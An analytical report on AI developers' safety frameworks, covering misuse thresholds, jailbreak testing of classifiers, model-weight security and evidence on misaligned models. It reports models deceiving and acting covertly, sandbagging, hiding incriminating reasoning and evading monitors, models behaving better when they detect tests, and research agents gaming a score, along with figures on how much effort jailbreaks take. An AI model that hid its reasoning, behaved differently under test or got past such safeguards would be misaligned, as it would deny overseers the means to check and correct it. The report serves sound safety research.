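The method has less data to draw on in biology. Breach reports can help correct forecasts of cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, or whether better models lead more people to try. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to give a number. Their preferred threshold would require evidence of uplift at the stages where materials and practical skill are the main obstacles, but they conclude that the estimates it needs do not yet exist.

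### Threat scenarios and "meaningful" help

The wording of capability thresholds leaves it unclear whether a model that makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a laboratory task has crossed one. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic's at being able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Two careful readers could agree on every result in the trial by Hong and colleagues and still disagree about whether the model meets either description. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to what matters but much harder to test.

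Meta's framework gives outsiders more to check because it connects abilities to threat scenarios. A biologist can ask, for example, whether the PhD-level proficiency that Meta names is really what the attacker lacks. The laboratory trial bears on that question because it suggests that novices do not easily acquire a model's proficiency. A developer's promise only to watch for meaningful uplift is too vague to criticise in this way.

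Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's threshold, which is met if, with the model's help, "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent". This describes a disaster clearly, but they mark the framework down because it doesn't include the probability of that disaster. A model could meet the threshold whether it enabled one novice in ten to make such an agent or one in a million.

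### The measurement critique and the cautious trigger

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a framework as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a developer infers it from test results, much as a court might infer the risk of reoffending from a criminal record. The instrument should be valid, meaning it measures what it claims to measure, and reliable, meaning different assessors would reach the same result.

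Kasirzadeh doubts that the thresholds and tests in Anthropic's original 2023 policy tracked real danger. The policy classified models one at a time, although several models that each fall below a threshold might be dangerous in combination. It relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and testers can find only what they have the skill and imagination to look for. It also gave no rigorous justification for the numbers of deaths and dollars in damage it used to define a catastrophe.

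Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but part of the criticism still applies. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company wrote of the lower biological threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Anthropic also acknowledged that many existing models would already meet the upper threshold if it were read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording.

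In cybersecurity, a model's threshold status can be an unreliable guide to its danger. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. Mythos Preview crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none. Judging the two models by threshold status would therefore have made GPT-5.5 seem more dangerous, although Mythos Preview was more capable on this test.

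A threshold that measures risk inaccurately can still be useful if it triggers safeguards early enough. Kasirzadeh takes a similar view, suggesting that until better tests exist, developers should set the higher thresholds much more conservatively and bear the burden of proving that a model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI also acted cautiously when they strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 without definitive evidence that either model had crossed a threshold. Both models were available in the laboratory trial, which found no large gain for novices. That could mean that the safeguards were unnecessary at the time, but we should also expect this result if a cautious trigger works, because it should activate safeguards before the danger is obvious.

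This defence has limits. A cautious threshold on virology questions gives no protection if the danger comes from an ability that nobody tests. And once all of a developer's new models cross the lower threshold, as Anthropic's leading models have since Opus 4, crossing it no longer distinguishes a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The developer then has to rely on the upper threshold, where the evidence is thinner. Google DeepMind has no upper biological threshold, and Anthropic called the case that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fall below its upper threshold "less clear".

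A cautious trigger also determines only when a developer should add safeguards. The strength they need depends on how much risk there is to remove, and nobody has a tested estimate of that risk for biological weapons.

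## What tests show about safeguards against misuse

Developers can test a safeguard by paying people to attack it and counting how often they succeed. In the tests published so far, the best safeguards stop nearly every attempt, but skilled people who keep trying usually get past them. How well a safeguard prevents misuse therefore depends heavily on how long real attackers would persist and what happens to them when they fail.

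### Where each safeguard intervenes

To fix his failing experiment with a model's help, the would-be weapon maker has to get access to a model that knows the answer, ask his question, receive a usable reply, and act on it before anyone notices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that the Forum's members use at these steps and the known weaknesses of those safeguards.

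Vetted access keeps attackers away from the most permissive models. The developer checks who its users are and what they want, and gives only approved people a version with fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes one such model, which OpenAI has for security researchers. The Forum warns that attackers can get in through approved users whose own security is poor. It adds that close monitoring may be inappropriate when approved users handle classified material.

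If developers remove dangerous documents from the training data, the model may not know the answer to a harmful question. But this can also remove biology that helps people develop vaccines. The model may still work out the missing knowledge from harmless material, or a user can supply it in the conversation. The Forum says that developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after training.

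If the model does know the answer, refusal training teaches it to decline. According to the Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability intact, so a small amount of further training can undo it. Too much refusal training also makes a model turn away people with ordinary medical questions.

Classifiers are separate filters that can catch what refusal training misses. An input classifier checks the user's question before the model replies, and an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Developers have to choose how strict to make these filters, because stricter ones stop more attacks but also block more legitimate users.

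Account monitoring can still stop a malicious user after the model has answered him. Staff review flagged conversations and may ban him or, in severe cases, report him to the police. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards on almost any question in a domain. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs detailed help with many steps and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so an attack that works once, on one question, is much less useful.

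About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to 15,000 dollars per report and paid out 95,000 dollars in all. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

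This prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a more practical version to block questions about chemical weapons and tested it with automatically generated attacks. It blocked over 95 per cent of attacks that used techniques not included in its training, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The study's two best-known results therefore describe different systems, since the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype and the 95 per cent figure comes from automated attacks on the later version.

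*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports serious weaknesses in the earlier design. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They also tested three newer designs, the last of which combines a larger classifier with a filter that uses little compute and reads the main model's internal activity.

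| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four attacks that fully defeated the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to find. In the first study, which used a much stricter filter, testers found no universal jailbreak. That was evidence that one was hard to find, but not that the approach ruled one out. The zero for the two-stage version calls for similar caution, because experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

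Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. It is clearly much cheaper to run than the other three designs. It refuses less real traffic than the earlier design, which refused 0.073 per cent, but slightly more than the two designs in between. The evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker, because the comparison depends on a single vulnerability. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities occur at random, there is roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none even if the final version is no better.

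A count of successful attacks can also make safeguards look worse than they are, because the tricks needed to get past a filter often make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but 49 and 32.3 per cent under two different jailbreaks. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive bad advice. But one jailbreak lowered the score less than the other, which is a reason to expect that somebody could find one that lowers it even less.

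### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' safeguards with their cooperation. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, though the work had become harder. Between two leading models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, roughly a fortyfold increase. Testers used a publicly known weakness to get past the first model's safeguards but needed a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

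That improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of AISI gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). The effort a developer puts into its defences appears to matter much more. A framework can cause a developer to make that effort, which counts in its favour, but we can't assume that safeguards will improve automatically as models become more capable.

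Cyber safeguards look weaker than biological ones. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, says AISI again found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing. Some took only hours, though the testers had much more access than an ordinary user. Cyber misuse is hard to block partly because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI says in that system card that its cyber safeguards focus on "making malicious use at scale harder", a more modest aim than stopping each attacker.

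For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against one model from each of four companies. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and about 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weakest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

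GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test even though AISI had repeatedly broken the safeguards on models in the same family. These results are compatible because FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically, whereas AISI's experts had privileged access and could invent new ones. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard for identifying models that are easy to misuse. A more skilled attacker may still get past the safeguards on a model that passes.

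Seven hours is a short time for someone planning a biological attack. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 156 hours each, and few of them completed the core tasks. The main obstacle is the expertise needed to find a jailbreak, which an attacker may not need if somebody else publishes one that works. Protection then depends on whether the developer fixes the weakness before an attacker uses it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. AISI has made the expertise less scarce with an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

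Bug bounties attract a wider range of attackers than one institute can employ, and they help developers fix weaknesses as well as measure them. OpenAI has run one for biology with GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.6 it also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. But participants look for what the rules reward. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading system instead of defeating the classifiers. On the other hand, participants had more help than a real novice would get, because Anthropic told them how the system worked and which of their answers had passed.

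### From blocked attempts to prevented attacks

A filter that blocks 95 per cent of test attacks may stop fewer than 95 per cent of attackers, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first exceeds 50 per cent at the fourteenth attempt.

If the developer bans an account after three blocked attempts, the attacker has to open a new one after each ban. The number of accounts he can get then limits how many times he can try.

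| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 1 | 5% |
| One account, with bans | 3 | 14% |
| Five accounts, with bans | 15 | 54% |
| Twenty accounts, with bans | 60 | 95% |
| No bans | 100 | 99.4% |

Banning accounts helps a great deal against an attacker who has only one, but hardly at all if he can easily open twenty, which is a reason to combine bans with identity checks. Bans also help more if he needs many answers. To get ten at a 5 per cent success rate, he needs about 200 attempts on average, and under the three-block rule he would use up about 64 accounts. But if his first success is a universal jailbreak, he can reuse it for the rest and needs only about seven accounts on average. A developer should therefore worry more about a rare universal jailbreak than about more numerous isolated failures, and Anthropic was right to design its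 tests around universal jailbreaks.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the filter either better or worse than the table suggests. Suppose 5 per cent of attackers know a technique that always works and the rest know only techniques that always fail. The test would still show a 95 per cent block rate, but after a hundred attempts each, only 5 per cent of the attackers would have succeeded. The rest would gain nothing by persisting unless they learned a new technique. Because the block rate alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which attempts are independent, it is more useful to know how long attackers of a given skill take to succeed. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested had a failure rate of about one in 198,000 attempts, yet the tester who found that failure needed only 30 hours.

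Safeguards also work better together when their errors are independent. Sharma and colleagues tested layers of safeguards on a sample of prompts from the 2025 bounty. The prompts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time with no safeguards and 14 per cent with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent, so the output classifier caught three-quarters of what the other layers missed. These results are encouraging for layered defences, but the prompts came from people trying to beat classifiers, so the test may understate how well refusal training works against cruder requests. Cunningham and colleagues later found that two classifiers of the same kind tended to make similar errors. A classifier paired with a filter that reads the model's internal activity made more independent errors and gave better protection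 than two classifiers.

All of these rates depend on what the testers asked. In the 2025 bounty, only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty got an answer to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. They also apply their results to a simplified model in which such an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process and otherwise gets partial information. In this model, the safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude when the process has many steps.

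The protection a classifier gives depends heavily on how many steps an attacker needs the model's help with. If partial information is never enough, an attacker who needs help with ten steps gets through all of them 0.6 per cent of the time. One who needs help with only three, as a trained microbiologist might, gets through about 22 per cent of the time. So the same classifier could protect well against novices but poorly against the people most likely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if the attacker had a universal jailbreak.

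Tests of this kind cannot measure deterrence, because everyone who takes part has agreed to attack. Some real attackers might give up after one refusal, or never try because they fear that the developer will report them. In that case, a test would underrate the safeguard. FAR.AI, by contrast, argues in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. There are no data on real attackers to support either view, but the large gap between the models with the strongest and weakest safeguards makes switching between models a serious concern.

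Detecting misuse after the fact may be more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. Someone who obtains a protocol still has to buy materials and spend weeks in a laboratory, so a developer that notices the conversation a few days later can alert the police in time. A cyberattack may be over within hours. Suppose an attacker with five accounts has a 54 per cent chance of getting an answer, as in the table, and later review catches half of those who succeed, which is an invented figure. The chance of getting the answer and escaping detection is then 27 per cent. The jailbreak tests measure only whether a filter stops an answer, so a developer would need separate evidence that its reviewers notice misuse and that somebody acts on their reports.

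The Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun to use such test results to estimate residual risk, with experts judging attackers' skills, resources and willingness to persist. It cautions that a test's findings may depend on how closely its incentives, tools and usage limits match those in the real world, and that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new methods.

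### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model's weights. The developer has no accounts to ban, users can leave out the classifiers, and AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Removing dangerous training data is the only safeguard that remains in place when a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it remains unclear how precise and effective the technique is in practice. The Forum's warning that users can put the missing knowledge back applies especially to published weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further. If a model crosses a biological threshold because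 of what it has learned, the developer cannot rely on tests of classifiers to justify publishing its weights, and keeping them private is safer.

Safeguards may be useful only for a limited time, even on closed models. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so an ability that only a few well-defended models have today will probably spread to less protected ones. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot easily use it. A government could use a year-long buffer to improve the screening of DNA orders, for example. If nobody prepares in that time, the safeguards will have delayed much of the risk without removing it.

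## Evidence on securing model weights and on preventing misaligned behaviour

Keeping a model's weights private protects the public only if nobody steals them, because a stolen copy is as unguarded as a published one. METR found that every framework in its original 2024 comparison committed the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Developers also promise, in less detail, to stop their models from acting against the developers' intentions. Both kinds of safeguard are harder to test than a filter on a chatbot.

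### RAND's security levels

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level has a benchmark listing the minimum measures, including tests, that the experts thought it would require.

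| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Tests that the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Outside reviews and bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own employees | Continuous penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, and attacks by an elite outside team with access to the design and code |
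| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Staged attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of its requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their non-profit task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They find that current commercial AI chips still lack some of the necessary protections, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

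Google's security target is lower. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version of the company's framework raised the security level for misuse risks to "2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google could therefore fully meet this level and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence agency.

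Like the version before it, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept weaker security for its model weights if similarly capable models are no better protected. If a capable state could steal the weights of every leading developer, each of them could still meet that condition.

### What audits, staged attacks and proofs can establish

RAND relied on expert judgement to decide which attackers each set of measures should stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A developer that implements all the SL4 measures has therefore done what many specialists would recommend, but nobody can say how likely a theft still is.

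Penetration tests are the closest equivalent to the jailbreak tests in the previous section. If a skilled team spends three months trying to reach the weights and fails, less skilled criminals would probably fail too. The result is weaker evidence about a state, which may know of vulnerabilities the testers don't, have a recruit inside the company or have leverage over one of its suppliers. To judge the result, an outsider also needs to know what the testers tried and how far they got. Google says in its framework that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and that it makes improvements based on the results, which describes its practice without showing how well its security held up.

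OpenAI said in August 2026 that it required its strictest security for work involving GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. Pausing work is expensive, so this is evidence of real effort, though not of how hard the weights are to steal.

Formal verification gives the strongest evidence, but only about a small part of the problem. Amazon describes writing a mathematical model of how a piece of software should behave, then proving that the code has every property of that model. It does this for components that handle encryption, authorisation and network security. It reruns the proofs whenever an engineer changes the code and rejects any change that fails. Outside reviewers have also examined the design of its Nitro servers, which Amazon built so that no employee can access them.

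A proof of this kind can rule out whole classes of software error, which failed attacks cannot do, however many there are. However, it covers only the properties that the engineers wrote down, and even a flawless encryption routine can fail to stop a bribed employee with legitimate access from copying the file. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. To use invented figures, if an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding through each of RAND's nine categories, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work is 37 per cent. If proofs closed two of the nine completely, it would still be 30 per cent.

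Some physical measures are easier to check. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the place where they are stored. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out 2 terabytes would take about 231 days. An auditor can measure the capacity of a cable, and the limit slows even an attacker who is already inside. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much legitimate use they would prevent. The limit also doesn't protect the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this know-how can leak in a brief conversation, and that such leaks could make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

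An absence of publicly known thefts would be weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If there were a 20 per cent chance that a state had stolen a particular model, and one in ten such thefts became known, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent. RAND does count one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those copies spread openly, but an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

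### What frameworks promise about misaligned models

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as an insider threat because it might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Many defences against spies would also help against such a model, but the group's draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

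Frameworks are also less developed on this risk than on misuse. Amazon sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but none for misaligned behaviour. The previous version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called its misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version adds criteria that allow Google to release a model that reaches the relevant level if safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

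The condition about tendencies is the difficult one to verify. The developer has to find out what a model would do when nobody is testing it, which a capability test does not measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and that this makes test results less trustworthy.

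A model that recognises tests can appear much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70 per cent of the tests, it will misbehave in 3 per cent of them. If further training only raises the share it recognises to 97 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.3 per cent. The training will look like a tenfold improvement, although users are no safer. Misuse testers have no equivalent problem, because a jailbreak that fails in a test has failed whether or not the model recognised the test.

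### Training against known failures

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to train OpenAI's reasoning models not to behave covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers gave the models written principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. One model, o3, then took covert actions 0.4 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent, across 26 evaluations with over 180 environments that differed greatly from the training tasks. Further searching still found rare and more serious failures.

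After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that being aware of a test made the models less likely to act covertly, and being unaware made them more likely to. They therefore could not rule out that part of the thirtyfold drop came from better recognition of tests. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the training directly taught the models not to act covertly, but nobody knows how much of it each accounts for.

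Anthropic has since investigated whether AI agents can do this kind of work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a small open model, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one further benchmark from the agents.

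The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures in that hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of these became a reported result.

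The experiment closest to a frontier developer's real situation used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, which guards against the complication in the 2025 study but does not remove any awareness the model already had.

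These results make it more plausible that a developer can fix a failure cheaply once it can measure that failure well. But a framework also has to deal with failures that are rare or that nobody has thought to measure, and for those the agents have nothing to optimise against. Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. A test of 1,000 tasks with no misbehaviour is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases a day for a model that carries out a million tasks daily. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer might well carry out before release.

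### Monitoring what a model writes while it reasons

Training may leave some dangerous tendencies in place, so a developer can also monitor the model as it works. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads these steps may detect a plan to break a rule before the model carries it out.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that this safeguard has become less reliable. Astra has more control over the content of its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being noticed, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's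 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged roughly half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but flags would halve either if Astra misbehaved half as often and the monitor was as good as before, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught 40 per cent of cases instead of 80. The second explanation is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI's monitors see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade. Still, the fall in flags has to be interpreted alongside that evidence, and OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit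 alignment that go beyond written reasoning.

The problem may grow if other companies copy Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more reasoning without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A framework that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning may therefore need new evidence that the monitoring works for each new architecture.

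### Findings that would strengthen the case

The evidence here is much weaker than for misuse safeguards. Jailbreak tests have problems, but they record how much effort people needed to defeat a safeguard. Amazon's framework contains no comparable figure for the theft of model weights. Tests for misaligned behaviour have produced many figures, but it is unclear how far any of them apply outside the test.

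This uncertainty is a reason for caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews the tests behind loss-of-control scenarios, rates the scenarios' plausibility as weak on present evidence. It attributes that rating to immature evaluation methods and explicitly does not conclude that the risk is low. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems are another reason for caution.

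The most useful new evidence on weight security would come from a serious attempt at theft. A developer could put a decoy file the same size as the weights behind its real defences, hire a team with the skills and access that RAND describes for SL4, and publish the team's budget, time and progress without revealing the weaknesses it found. Governments could also publish rough counts of undisclosed attacks on AI companies. Even then, a test team of a few dozen people would fall far short of the attacker that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

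For misaligned behaviour, researchers most need tests that models cannot distinguish from ordinary work, which are also a priority in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If a model misbehaved equally rarely in such tests and in a large sample of real use, and continued to do so after further training, evaluation awareness would no longer be a good explanation for its low scores. Developers also need to know how much their monitors miss. They can estimate this by telling a model to attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitor catches it, which works whether or not the model would misbehave unprompted. OpenAI's tests of Astra were of this kind, and although the results were bad, they are some of the most informative evidence available.

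## Written arguments that safeguards are sufficient

Before a developer releases a model, someone has to reason from test results, such as a jailbreak that took seven hours to find or a monitor that missed some planted sabotage, to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check that reasoning only if the developer writes it down. The usual format is the safety case, which comes from older safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, think AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offer safety cases as one way to do so.

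### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that a chatbot will add no more than ten expected deaths a year from biological weapons. The author divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The evidence may be a test result, a written procedure or an expert's opinion. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it nearly always needs assumptions. Suppose a developer claims that a would-be weapon maker would need months to get past its filters. The evidence is that hired testers needed months, and the developer assumes that the weapon maker is no better at this than the testers. A reader who knows of a jailbreak for sale can dispute that assumption without disputing the test results.

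The easiest argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because then the developer doesn't have to defend its safeguards. Once a model has the ability, or tests can no longer rule it out, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would work even if people, or the model itself, tried to get past them. For risks such as sabotage, the developer may also argue that the model can be trusted not to do harm even where nothing would stop it. That argument offers little assurance about misuse, since a user can still get help from a trustworthy model by lying about his purpose.

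### From testers' hours to expected deaths

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose chatbot, without safeguards, could meaningfully help novices cause large-scale harm. They claim that with safeguards the chatbot adds no more expected harm than some threshold. To support this, they argue that it could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one route to harm, that testing and quick repairs keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place throughout.

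Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Hired testers and bounty hunters try to get answers, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them but lets them continue, so that their search for jailbreaks isn't interrupted. It then adds the time they would need to open a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is a function E(r), the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards.

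The developer then has to work out how many attackers would give up because of the extra time. Experts estimate the number of serious attempts a year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and the chance p(t) that an attempt succeeds after time t. The expected harm is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices spend. The developer calculates this for a world without the chatbot and for a world with the safeguarded chatbot, and the difference is the uplift. To find p for the safeguarded chatbot, Clymer and colleagues start from the unguarded one. A novice who can usefully put Q requests a day to an unguarded model gets r answers in r/Q days. With safeguards he needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success:

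p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards only slow an attack down, so they prevent harm only if attackers run out of patience.

In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and jailbreaking triples the time everything takes. A novice who gives up after three months then gets only as far as he would have in one month with a model without safeguards.

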